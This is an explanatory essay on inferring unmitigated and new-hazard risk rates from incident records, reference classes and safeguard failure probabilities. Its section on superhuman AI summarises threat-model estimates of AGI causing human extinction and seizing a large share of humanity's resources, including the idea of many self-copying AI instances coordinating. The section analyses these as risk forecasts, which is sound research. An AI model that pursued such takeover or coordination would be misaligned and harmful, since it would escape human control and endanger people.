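# Estimating the risk of a new hazard from incident records kept under existing safeguards

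## Incidents, exposure and safeguards: what a recorded rate means

Hospitals, fire services, airlines, laboratories and regulators keep incident records, which list the harmful events within their area of responsibility. People usually divide the number of recorded events by the amount of activity that produced them and treat the result as a rate. They do this even for hazards with no history, because there is often little other evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on quantifying the dangers of artificial intelligence, says that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on. It describes historical incident data as a useful but coarse first input.

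Most of these records come from places that already had safeguards. A chemical works keeps its accident log with the alarms switched on, so the log contains only the accidents that the alarms did not prevent. It does not show what would happen without the alarms, or with a hazard they cannot detect, so an analyst has to infer this.

### The terms

A pan of oil catching fire on a kitchen stove illustrates most of the ideas needed to read an incident record.

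An *incident* is an event that caused harm and fits the record's definition. If the cook burns a hand, a record of injuries would count it as an incident but a record of deaths would not. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck, as when the cook puts a lid on the pan and the flames go out.

Record-keepers differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm and classes near misses under "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes what its editors call an "alleged harm or near harm event" (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026). A near miss involving AI would therefore add to the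 database's count of incidents but not to a count based on the OECD definition.

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which harm could occur. For kitchen fires, a natural unit is the household-year, meaning one household living in its home for one year. A city has more kitchen fires than a village, but this doesn't show that its residents cook less carefully, because the city also has more households. Exposure can be measured in more than one unit. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) use an example limit of one event per million taxi operations for aircraft running off the side of a runway while taxiing. They show that this limit can be restated per flight hour using the average duration of a taxi operation. If taxi operations later grew longer, the two limits would no longer be equivalent.

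A *demand* is an occasion on which harm would follow unless a safeguard worked. For example, a pan catches fire while the cook is asleep in the next room, and only the smoke alarm can prevent an injury. A *safeguard* is anything that prevents a demand, stops it from causing harm, or limits the harm. Staying beside the stove prevents the demand, an alarm that wakes the cook can prevent an injury, and a closed kitchen door limits how far the fire spreads.

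The *failure probability* of a safeguard, or a set of safeguards, is the chance that it does not stop a demand. For a single device, engineers use the average probability of failure on demand, which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define as the average probability that the device cannot perform its safety function if a demand occurs. For household smoke alarms, the American fact sheet *Important Fire Facts* reports that in fires large enough to set off an alarm, hard-wired alarms operated 91% of the time and battery-powered ones 75%. Those figures are old and cover only the alarm. Someone must still wake up and act when it sounds, so the alarm and sleeper together presumably fail more often than the alarm does.

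The *recording probability* is the chance that somebody notices an incident that has happened, reports it and enters it in the record. A cook who burns a hand, for example, may well tell nobody. Greene's *Comparison of the characteristics of fire and non-fire households* describes a telephone survey that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission ran in 2004 and 2005. It asked households about any unwanted flames or smoke that "could have caused damage to life and property if left unchecked", a definition that includes near misses. The survey led to an estimate of 7.4 million unwanted home fires a year, of which fire departments attended only 3.4%.

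Some of the missing fires were serious enough to injure people. The survey estimated 130,000 injuries a year, while official statistics for fires that departments attended averaged 13,075. Attended fires caused more injuries per fire, with one for every 29.1 fires compared with one for every 56.9 in the survey. An official record of this kind therefore covers a small and unusually severe selection of fires, and it still omits most of the injuries.

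The survey has its own recording probability, because people forget fires. Respondents reported fewer fires the further back the interviewers asked, and they forgot minor fires sooner, so the annual estimate uses only the last two weeks before the interview for minor fires and the last three weeks for more serious ones. That left 257 households with a fire as the basis for the national estimate. The exact total is therefore somewhat uncertain, but forgetting can't explain the wide gap between the survey and the official count, because it would, if anything, make the survey's figure too low.

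A safeguard can also change which incidents are recorded. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, from the US National Fire Protection Association, explains that occupants have often already dealt with the fire, and that those without a monitored alarm system may see no need to call the fire department. Of two identical small fires, the statistics may therefore include only the one in a home whose alarm alerts an outside service.

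Professionals also miss many incidents. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), took harm events that an earlier review had found among hospital patients and checked whether the hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had captured them. Of 266 events, 49% were absent and the inspectors could not tell for another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. So a low recording probability and a narrow definition of "incident" can be hard to tell apart from outside, and either one makes a hospital look safer than it is.

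A *reference class* is the set of past cases used to estimate a new one, and a *base rate* is the frequency of the outcome in that class, which serves as a starting estimate. A tenant about to move into a flat, for example, might wonder how likely a fire is. If the reference class is all American households, the survey gives a base rate of 1.13% with at least one fire in the previous 90 days. But Greene also found that renters had about twice the odds of owners, so a class of renters only would give the tenant a higher starting estimate. Choosing between the two classes is a separate problem.

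### An invented case

Suppose several industrial sites run the same hazardous process. Each site has two safeguards: an automatic cut-off, which stops the process when a reading leaves its permitted range, and a human check, in which a staff member looks over the process and can stop it by hand. The operators keep a shared record of harmful events, which contains 5 events over 10,000 site-years. A site-year is one site operating for one year. The recorded rate is therefore 5 events per 10,000 site-years.

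We learn something from that, but not much, because there is no count of how often the safeguards were needed. The process may have got into trouble six times in all those years and been caught once, or it may have got into trouble thousands of times, with the cut-off dealing with nearly every case before anyone noticed. Either history would leave the same five entries. A log of near misses would help to distinguish them, and some industries keep one. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points to aviation's mature confidential reporting systems and finds less standardised equivalents in healthcare AI and content moderation.

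### Three rates

The *recorded rate* is the number of incidents in the record divided by the exposure, and for the invented sites it is known exactly. The *mitigated rate* is the true rate of harm under the existing safeguards, including harm that nobody recorded. The two rates differ because of unreported events and chance. Five events are few enough that the next 10,000 site-years could easily bring two or nine, even if nothing changed at the sites.

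The *unmitigated rate* is the rate of harm that the same activity would produce without specified safeguards. Estimating it from the mitigated rate requires the probability that those safeguards fail and a correction that is valid only under certain conditions.

"The risk without safeguards" has no definite value until someone names the safeguards that are removed and those that remain. The invented sites have one unmitigated rate without the human check, another without the cut-off, and a third without either. They also have fences, training and a nearby fire brigade, which an estimate could likewise treat as present or absent.

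The U.S. Department of Energy's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014) tells nuclear safety analysts to take each initiating event, such as an earthquake or an electric short, and estimate how likely and how severe the resulting accident would be, assuming there are no preventive or mitigative controls. Preventive controls remove the hazard, halt the accident or make a release of dangerous material less likely, while mitigative controls reduce the consequences of a release. The analysts may have to define some starting conditions for the unprotected scenario to make sense. They then identify the controls and repeat the evaluation with the controls in place to see how effective they are.

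The standard sorts likelihoods into broad bands. The "unlikely" band, for example, runs from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand per year. Such rough estimates are good enough for the standard's purpose of deciding what controls a facility needs.

Denney and Pai make the same comparison for an aircraft that taxis by itself. Without any barriers, running off the side of the runway falls in the most frequent of five likelihood bands. Four barriers act before the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, and emergency braking acts if it does. With these in place, the likelihood drops to the second-rarest band, but the severity stays the same.

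In both examples the analysts start from the unprotected case and add protection. Someone with an incident record has to start from what happened with protection and estimate what would have happened without it. This is harder because the five entries in the invented record are only the events that ended in harm, whereas the nuclear analyst begins with a list of initiating events.

Which rate to use depends on the decision. The mitigated rate is the right one for deciding whether to carry on as now. A family living beside one of the invented sites, or an insurer renewing the site's policy, wants to know how often harm happens with the cut-off and the human check in place, however well they work. An unmitigated rate would exaggerate the danger.

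A mitigated rate applies to the future only if the safeguards stay as they are now, and they may weaken. Denney and Pai describe what safety researchers call practical drift, in which operators relax one barrier after another to improve performance. For example, an airport might tolerate wider deviations from the centreline in good weather so that aircraft clear the runway sooner. When nothing goes wrong, people stop seeing the deviations as violations, and the lack of incidents hides the growing risk. A mitigated rate from the early years of a record may therefore reflect stronger safeguards than those now in place.

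Suppose a manager at one of the sites proposes ending the human check to save money, because five events in 10,000 site-years is a small number. The number may be small because of the check. The manager needs to know the unmitigated rate with the check gone and the cut-off still working, which the recorded rate doesn't measure directly. The recorded rate doesn't prove the manager wrong either, since the same five entries could come from sites where the check never caught anything.

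The unmitigated rate is also the relevant one when a safeguard was never installed, as at a new site without a cut-off, or when the safeguard does not work against the hazard in question. A smoke alarm does not detect carbon monoxide, so a house with one in every room is as unprotected from that gas as a house with none, even if its fire record is good.

### What makes a hazard new

A hazard can be new because of its cause, its setting or its scale. Aircraft have always been able to leave the runway, but the one in Denney and Pai's example estimates its position with a neural network, which is software trained on data. They warn that such technology may cause performance to drift from its approved level of risk in unforeseen ways. An old cause can also be in a new setting. Perset and Aranda give the example of a chemical plant, where an explosion is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely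 populated area. Scale matters at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where physicists want as much energy in the beam as they can get. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, notes that the possible damage from losing control of the beam grows with that energy.

The collider also had an accident with a known cause that its existing safeguards were not built to handle. Its engineers knew that the liquid helium that cools the magnets could escape into the tunnel, and an earlier risk analysis had set a "maximum credible incident" for such a leak. On 19 September 2008, during powering tests, an electrical fault developed into an arc that wrecked equipment and released several tonnes of helium. The flow was substantially greater than the supposed maximum. The laboratory then reassessed the scenario and modified its protection. Even if the earlier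 safeguards had handled every smaller leak without damage, that record would have been evidence only about protection against smaller leaks.

### Two inferences

Anyone who applies the invented sites' figure of 5 in 10,000 elsewhere is making one or both of two inferences. One is that a new hazard will cause incidents about as often as an old one did. *RiskLens* (2026), a study of how people use past AI incidents to judge a new product, turns this inference into questions about which circumstances enabled the failure, whether they are present in the new case, and what would prevent a similar outcome. Those circumstances include the safeguards of the old case.

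The other inference is from protected to unprotected operation. It can arise without a new hazard, as it did for the manager who wanted to end the human check, but the two inferences are often made together. Suppose the sites switch to a new raw material with a dangerous reaction that the cut-off cannot sense. Anyone who still uses the old rate assumes both that the new material will cause problems as often as the old one did and that losing the cut-off makes no difference.

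## When a past frequency can stand in for a new hazard

The tenant moving into a flat belongs to broad classes, such as American households and renters, and to narrower ones, such as people who rarely fry anything or whose building has hard-wired alarms. Each class has its own frequency of fires. Counting more fires makes each frequency more precise, but it doesn't show which one the tenant should use.

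Philosophers call this the reference class problem: the probability of an event can change depending on how we classify the event. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, at least in any version that gives people guidance. Many philosophers had treated it as a flaw in frequentism, the theory that a probability is a frequency in some class. But a theory that a probability is only a degree of belief gives no guidance if any degree of belief is allowed. If beliefs ought to fit the evidence, we still have to decide which frequency is the relevant evidence. In *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) makes a similar reply to a proposal that doctors should treat probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient.

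Hájek answers that a probability is always relative to a class. The chance of a fire given that someone rents and the chance given that someone lives in America are both correct, even if they differ. He concedes that this doesn't settle which one to act on.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible but of limited use. Splitting the 257 households with a fire in Greene's survey by whether they rent, how they cook and what alarms they have would soon produce groups with two fires or none. The advice also doesn't settle which class to use when two overlap and neither contains the other. If renters have more fires than average and people who live alone have fewer, a renter who lives alone has two candidate rates, unless somebody has counted renters who live alone.

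*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small across many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million policies can see which way of sorting customers best predicts claims. That usually isn't possible for a new hazard, because it is an individual case with no incidents yet.

### When a rate carries over

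A past frequency is a fair estimate for a new hazard if five things are much the same in the old cases and the new one: the causes of harm, the unit of exposure, the safeguards, the recording, and the process itself over time. When one of them differs, an analyst can often work out whether the estimate is too high or too low, even if not by how much.

A past frequency that pools different causes can misstate the risk from a new one. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff cites research on mammals that people introduced to islands. He roughly estimates that each new predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while each new herbivore didn't raise it. An analyst who pooled all introduced mammals would get a rate that is too low for the next predator and too high for the next herbivore.

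A mismatch in the unit of exposure is easy to miss because the number looks the same. In *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay published by MIRI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, a former ExxonMobil engineer puts the failure rate of crewed space launches at close to 1% per launch. For an agency that launched once a year, the annual rate would also be about 1%. If a new programme planned ten launches a year and used that annual figure, its estimate would be about ten times too low.

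A difference in safeguards usually skews the estimate in a predictable direction. The record of sites with a working cut-off gives too low a rate for a site without one, and too high a rate for a site with better protection. Safeguards that look the same on paper can also differ in practice. The same engineer describes hidden failures, such as a valve stuck open unnoticed because nobody needs to close it until a furnace malfunctions. A plant with a stuck valve is more dangerous than the record of plants with working valves suggests.

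Recording can also bias the estimate in either direction. The hospital systems missed so many harm events that a rate based on their records would be far too low for predicting how many patients come to harm. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, so its rate would be too high for predicting actual harm if recording were otherwise complete.

The last condition is that the process should be stable, unlike the one behind famines in the twentieth century. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the Berkeley AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, lists nine famines in the first half of the century that each killed at least 0.1% of the world's people, and one in the second half. Someone who projected the earlier rate forward in 1950 would have predicted nine and seen one. Steinhardt thinks better food production and storage plausibly explain the fall. Major wars fell from five to one,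 which he attributes to American dominance, and he warns that this dominance may now be unwinding. If it is, a war rate estimated from the second half of the century will be too low.

### Counting catastrophes since 1500

Steinhardt's larger aim was to estimate a base rate for the worst things that happen to humanity. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He then kept the events that lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1% of humanity. Eleven have happened in the about 523 years since 1500, a rate of 2.1% a year, which he rounds to 2%. For events that kill at least 10%, he gives 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance over 25 years.

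The 2% comes from counting events, but Steinhardt got the 0.2% by fitting a curve. The table of events in Steinhardt's draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, has nothing since 1500 above 3.1%, the toll of the Second World War. Only two events in the table pass 10%: the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, at 14.9%, and the Black Death in the fourteenth, at 27.2%. The events above 1% roughly follow Zipf's law, under which frequency is inversely proportional to severity, so events ten times as deadly are a tenth as frequent.

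Two events above 10% since the year 1 make about 0.1% a year, which is half the fitted figure, but with only two events the difference means little. For the period since 1500, the fit looks worse near the 1% threshold. By the fit, raising the threshold to 1.5% should cut the eleven events to about seven, but it leaves only three (the Second World War, the 1918 influenza and an epidemic in Mexico in the 1540s). Most of the eleven are between 1.1% and 1.4%, and Steinhardt says that many historical numbers rest on guesswork. If the true tolls were all a quarter lower, only four events would still qualify and the rate would drop from 2% a year to under 1%.

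The curve also fails below 1%. It predicts an event that kills at least 0.1% about once every five years, but the list has one roughly every twelve. Steinhardt suggests that small events may be underreported or that the true curve may have a different shape. If the shape is different, extrapolating upwards to disasters that have never happened could give a very different figure at 10% or beyond.

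The choice of period makes at least as much difference. Sorting the events in Steinhardt's table by starting date gives the following.

| Period | Events killing at least 1% | Rate per year | Events killing at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–1499 | 5 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 1500–1899 | 7 | 1.8% | 0 |
| 1900–1949 | 4 | 8% | 0 |
| 1950–2023 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The low rate before 1500 probably reflects poor records. Steinhardt suspects reporting bias because catastrophes of every kind appear to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. This includes famines, which better technology should have made rarer. Starting in 1500 removes only some of this bias, and it also excludes both of the events above 10%, which matter most at the higher threshold.

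The empty last row is harder to interpret. If catastrophes occurred independently with a 2% chance each year, there would be about a one in five chance of going 74 years without one. So the lack of catastrophes since 1950 could be luck, or the world could have become safer, and we can't tell which from the count. Someone who thinks the world has become safer would use a rate well below 2%.

Calendar years may be the wrong unit for a past frequency. Steinhardt raises the possibility that catastrophes keep pace with economic growth, and notes that world output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900. His table lists twelve events before 1900 and four after, so the rate since 1900 is about five times the earlier rate per year, but a third of it per doubling of output.

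All of these figures are mitigated rates as well. People had granaries, quarantines and treaties in many of these centuries, and nobody has a list of the famines and epidemics those measures prevented.

### Reference classes for superhuman AI

Freitas-Groff asks how likely it is that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, would cause human extinction. AGI doesn't exist, so it has no record. He therefore collects several classes to which it might belong and works out how often catastrophe occurs in each. These are his figures over a fifty-year period.

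| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products | near 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |

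The classes differ enormously, and so do the estimates within a class. For newly capable species, one starting point is that half of all megafauna species (the largest animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only member of the class, the figure is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows they have driven nothing extinct. The average is 6.25% across the eight species of great ape, and 0.11% across all 450 or so primate species. These figures all rest on the same fact about megafauna and differ only in how they define an intelligent species.

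Similarly, no invention has wiped out humanity, so the raw frequency is zero. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff starts from a standard statistical assumption, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives an estimate of 0.5/(n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction. Seven inventions give about 6%, and eighty-one give 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how many past inventions one regards as threatening, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that his list is subjective.

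The other classes have more obvious defects. The product class consists largely of recalled cars and withdrawn drugs, and a recall is far less severe than an extinction. Freitas-Groff expects AGI to be more damaging than accidental threats such as asteroids, because asteroids don't pursue goals. He calls the fit of his distributions to past AI incidents tenuous and poor. The geometric mean for the AI incident class is also higher than the highest estimate in that class, which is impossible, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

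To combine the classes, he starts with equal weights, reduces the weight of estimates that largely repeat one another, and then raises the weight of classes for which he finds the case especially strong. Newly capable species get the most weight, followed by known extinction threats, and the rest get far less. He describes the weights as intuitive and invites readers to change them in his spreadsheet.

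The result depends heavily on the method of averaging. The weighted arithmetic mean across all classes is 3.75%, while the geometric mean, for which he multiplies the odds together and takes a root, is 0.03%. They differ more than a hundredfold because high estimates dominate the arithmetic mean and low ones pull down the geometric mean. His overall range for extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He also uses classes such as governments and corporations to estimate that AGI would control 5% to 60% of humanity's current resources.

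Species drive one another extinct over thousands of years. Freitas-Groff assumes that AGI would act faster, so he uses estimates of computing speed to convert fifty years of AGI into a longer period of biological time. The unit of exposure in the table's second row therefore depends partly on an assumption about AGI.

### For and against starting from a base rate

Freitas-Groff cites research on forecasting to support making an estimate despite this wide spread. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo concluded that a forecast based on past cases is much more likely to be realistic than one based on the details of the case at hand, if people apply both methods with equal skill. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. These findings come from questions whose answers eventually became known, so applying them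 to a hazard without precedent requires a further inference. But the alternative is often to rely on a vivid story, and Steinhardt observes that most stories are far too specific to be probable.

People who start from a base rate also have to say what they think is different about the new case. Steinhardt notes that people have developed a great many technologies and none has yet killed 1% of humanity within a decade. Someone who expects a new technology to do so can't just point to its novelty. They have to name a property it shares with the wars, famines and epidemics that did kill on that scale, which other people can then examine. Other people can also check the base rate more easily than a hunch, by recounting the events or changing the threshold.

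Critics complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks whichever class favours it, as both sides did when choosing which laboratories to count in the dispute about engineered influenza. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. He says some classes are more plausible than others, and it is useful to see which one a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. In his own figures, worry about AI rises with the weight given to what humans did to other animals, so people who disagree about AI can at least argue about that weight.

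The case against base rates is strongest when the new hazard has a decisive cause that no past case shares. Steinhardt's figures on extinction illustrate this. Fossils suggest that a species has about a one in a million chance of dying out in any year. A forecaster who knew this 50,000 years ago would have expected about 4% of species to disappear over the next 40,000 years. In fact, about 34% of large and medium-sized mammal species disappeared, and the review Steinhardt follows attributes the losses mainly to humans, with climate change contributing. The base rate was too low by a factor of about eight. Using the other great apes as the reference class would have given an even worse forecast, since they had no record of causing such extinctions.

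Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make this objection for advanced AI in *Dark Speculation*. They use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has yet imagined. A past frequency covers only the first group. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Writing scenarios widens the list of dangers, but an underwriter who has to put a probability on an unprecedented event faces the reference class problem again. Carpenter and colleagues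 accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty.

People can sometimes estimate a risk without a past frequency. MIRI's engineer recalls that some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. There had been no atomic explosions to learn from, but the scientists understood the physical laws well enough to calculate what would happen. The engineer complains that superhuman AI has neither a record nor a comparable theory, so estimates rest on arguments about how intelligent minds behave, and people disagree widely about those arguments.

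### Adjusting the rate

The usual compromise is to start from the base rate and adjust it for specific differences. This works best when there is separate data on the difference. Six of Steinhardt's eleven catastrophes were famines. If modern farming and food storage have ended famines on that scale, the remaining five events give a rate of about 1% a year instead of 2%. Anyone can check that premise against the famine record since 1950, and reverse the adjustment if famines return.

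This subtraction isn't quite right, because the causes interact. Steinhardt points out that famine had weakened Europe's population before the Black Death arrived. Without great famines, epidemics would probably kill fewer people too, so subtracting only the famines leaves the new rate somewhat too high.

His adjustment for AI, by contrast, rests on his judgement. He starts with the 5% chance of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity over 25 years, and expects AI to add 10 percentage points. He argues that AI can copy itself and adapt quickly, that many copies could coordinate better than people do, and that lost jobs could cause political unrest. He also gives reasons for a smaller figure, such as the harmless record of other technologies and the help AI might give against famine. He gives no frequency for any of these reasons, so the eleven events since 1500 can't be used to check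 the 10 points, which make up two-thirds of the resulting 15%.

Freitas-Groff prefers to adjust by multiplying the odds. An argument that makes extinction ten times as likely relative to survival multiplies the odds by ten, which raises his two overall averages from 0.03% to 0.3% and from 4% to 29%. Two people who started from these different averages would still end up about a hundredfold apart, even if they agreed on the strength of the argument.

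An analyst can also count the same difference twice. Suppose an analyst chooses newly capable species as the reference class because AGI would be more intelligent than people, and then raises the estimate for the same reason. The megafauna figure already includes the effect of one species greatly outthinking the others. Only a further difference could justify raising the estimate, such as how much wider the intelligence gap between AGI and humans might be than the gap between humans and mammoths. We have no records from which to estimate that difference.

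## Working back from the recorded rate to the rate without safeguards

Safeguards are one difference between an old record and a new hazard, and an analyst can sometimes correct for them with arithmetic. To do so, the analyst needs to know how often the safeguards fail and what fraction of incidents people record, neither of which is in the incident record.

### The formula

Take the invented industrial sites again. Before an event appears in their shared record, the process has to get into trouble, which is a demand. The automatic cut-off and the human check then both have to fail on that demand, and afterwards somebody has to notice the harm and enter it. On average, entries therefore appear at this rate:

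*recorded rate = demands per unit of exposure × failure probability × recording probability*

The failure probability is the chance that all the safeguards fail on the same demand, and the recording probability applies only to events that did harm. With these definitions, the formula holds whether or not the safeguards fail independently, but estimating the numbers to put into it requires assumptions about how their failures are related.

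The first two factors multiplied together are the mitigated rate. So an analyst who divides the recorded rate by the recording probability gets the mitigated rate, and dividing again by the failure probability gives the demand rate. Without the safeguards every demand does harm, so the demand rate is also the unmitigated rate:

*unmitigated rate = recorded rate ÷ (failure probability × recording probability)*

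The sites recorded 5 events in 10,000 site-years, or 0.0005 per site-year. Suppose that staff record half of all incidents, that the cut-off fails on one demand in ten, and that the human check fails on one in five. There were then about 10 incidents, and the mitigated rate is 0.001 per site-year. If the safeguards fail independently, both fail on one demand in fifty, so 10 incidents imply 500 demands. The unmitigated rate is therefore 0.05 per site-year, 100 times the recorded rate, or one harmful event every twenty years at each site.

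Working forwards from 500 demands confirms this. The cut-off stops 450, the human check stops 40 of the remaining 50, the other ten do harm, and staff record five of those.

The manager who wants to end only the human check needs a smaller correction. The cut-off would still stop 450 of the 500 demands, and the other 50 would all cause harm. The resulting rate would be 0.005 incidents per site-year, five times the mitigated rate.

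For a new hazard, the analyst starts from the old mitigated rate and multiplies it by two ratios:

*new rate = old mitigated rate × (new demand rate ÷ old demand rate) × (new failure probability ÷ old failure probability)*

Suppose the sites switch to the raw material with a dangerous reaction that the cut-off cannot detect, and their chemists expect it to cause trouble twice as often as the old one, so the ratio of demand rates is 2. Only the human check still works, so the failure probability rises from one in fifty to one in five, a ratio of 10. The expected rate of harm is 0.001 × 2 × 10, or 0.02 per site-year. If the human check couldn't detect the reaction either, the failure probability would be 1 and the formula would give the unmitigated rate of the new hazard, 0.1 per site-year.

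The ratio of demand rates is often the least well-supported number in this calculation. The chemists' factor of two is based on data only if they have tested the reaction. Otherwise it is a judgement, like the 10 percentage points that Steinhardt added for AI, and it raises the reference class problem again.

Records with no incidents require a different method, because the formula gives a rate of zero for them whatever the probability.

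### When safeguards fail together

Multiplying one in ten by one in five is valid only if the two failures are independent, and they often aren't. A power cut could disable the cut-off and leave the staff unable to see their instruments. Sakharov gives such common-cause failures as one reason engineers at the Large Hadron Collider can't reduce safety to a separate limit on each quantity.

Suppose that each safeguard at the invented sites still fails as often as before, but that both fail together on 5% of demands instead of 2%. The same five entries and about ten incidents would then have come from fewer demands.

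| Over 10,000 site-years | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 500 | 200 |
| Demands on which the cut-off fails | 50 | 20 |
| Demands on which the human check would fail | 100 | 40 |
| Demands on which both fail | 10 | 10 |
| Unmitigated rate per site-year | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Unmitigated rate as a multiple of the recorded rate | 100 | 40 |
| Rate per site-year without the human check only | 0.005 | 0.002 |

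Ten incidents are 5% of 200 demands, so demands arose much less often than the assumption of independence implied. The human check also contributes less than that assumption implied. It fails on one demand in five overall, but on half of the demands that get past the cut-off, the only ones where the sites need it. If the manager ended the check, the rate of harm would double. Someone who had tested the check on ordinary days, found that it failed one time in five, and assumed independence would have predicted a fivefold increase.

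Engineers rightly regard wrongly assuming that safeguards fail independently as dangerous in design, because it makes the predicted incident rate too low. When an analyst works back from the record, the same assumption makes the estimated rate without safeguards too high. Suppose it gives a failure probability of 2% when the true one is 5%, and the true demand rate is 0.02 per site-year. An engineer designing a new site multiplies the demand rate by the failure probability and predicts 0.0004 incidents per site-year, when the true figure is 0.001. An analyst who starts from a recorded rate of 0.001 divides by the failure probability and gets an unmitigated rate of 0.05 per site-year, when the true one is 0.02. Each result is wrong by a factor of 2.5.

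Both errors reverse if the safeguards tend to fail at different times. Staff who know that the cut-off is out of service may watch the process more closely, so that the two fail together on fewer than 2% of demands. The rate without safeguards would then be above 0.05.

An analyst can set bounds on the unmitigated rate without knowing how much the failures overlap. The cut-off fails on 10% of demands, so the two safeguards can't fail together more often than that. The unmitigated rate is therefore at least 0.01 per site-year, or 20 times the recorded rate. If the failures coincide at least as often as they would by chance, the unmitigated rate is between 0.01 and 0.05.

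Overlap can also come from pooling sites of different quality, even if no single fault disables both safeguards. Suppose the cut-off fails on 2% of demands and the human check on 4% at half the sites, while the figures at the other half are 18% and 36%. The averages are still one in ten and one in five, and the failures are independent at each site. But both safeguards fail on 0.08% of demands at the good sites and about 6.5% at the bad ones, which averages 3.3% if the two groups have the same number of demands. This lowers the estimate of the unmitigated rate from 0.05 to 0.03. A shared record from many operators probably always has some overlap of this kind, since an operator who neglects one safeguard is likely to neglect others.

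Designers can reduce overlap by keeping safeguards separate. ATLAS, one of the large detectors at the collider, has a safety system that can shut down equipment without relying on the detector's day-to-day control system. According to Sakharov, the designers also built redundancy into the safety system. The simple multiplication is closer to being justified for records from equipment like this.

### How far the answer can move

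In practice, the failure probabilities are never known exactly. Suppose the engineers trust each of their two figures only to within a factor of two, so the cut-off fails on 5% to 20% of demands and the human check on 10% to 40%. If both figures are at the low end and the failures are independent, both safeguards fail on 0.5% of demands. If both figures are at the high end and the failures overlap as much as possible, both safeguards fail on 20%.

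The other two inputs are also uncertain. Five recorded events are consistent with a long-run average of 1.6 to 11.7 events over the same exposure (95% interval). The recording probability might be anywhere from a third to three-quarters. The table shows how the unmitigated rate changes when one input varies and the other two keep their original values.

| Input | Range | Unmitigated rate per site-year | Highest ÷ lowest |
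|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded events | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0.016 to 0.117 | 7 |
| Recording probability | one-third to three-quarters | 0.033 to 0.075 | 2 |
| Probability that both safeguards fail | 0.5% to 20% | 0.005 to 0.2 | 40 |

Uncertainty about the safeguards' failure probability alone gives estimates from one harmful event in 200 site-years to one in five, a 40-fold range. If the three errors are unrelated, combining them widens the range to about 70-fold, so most of the uncertainty comes from the failure probability. More incident data therefore wouldn't help much. With a record ten times as long, containing 50 events, the range due to the event count would shrink to less than twofold, but the range due to the failure probability would still be 40-fold.

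The correction factor is harder to estimate when the safeguards are good. If a cut-off fails one time in ten, engineers who test it 100 times will see about ten failures, enough for a rough figure. If a pair of safeguards fails together only once in 10,000 demands, 1,000 trials will probably show no joint failures. The engineers would then have to multiply the separate failure rates and guess how closely the failures are linked, and nobody could say with confidence whether the correction factor should be 1,000 or 10,000.

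Averaging several plausible failure probabilities before calculating the rate introduces a further error. Suppose the recorded rate is 0.001, and failure probabilities of 1% and 3% are equally likely. Their average, 2%, gives a rate without safeguards of 0.05. But 1% gives a rate of 0.1 and 3% gives 0.033, and the average of those rates is 0.067. It is safer to calculate the rate for each plausible failure probability and report the range.

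The estimate is just as sensitive to the effectiveness of safeguards that limit harm rather than prevent it. The U.S. Department of Energy's FAQ on its standard for nuclear facilities (DOE, 2026) gives the example of an air filter that is 99.9% efficient and so cuts the consequences of a release by a factor of 1,000. To estimate the unfiltered release, someone would multiply the amount of radioactive material measured after the filter by 1,000. If the filter actually stopped only 99.5%, the right multiplier would be 200, and the estimate would be five times too high.

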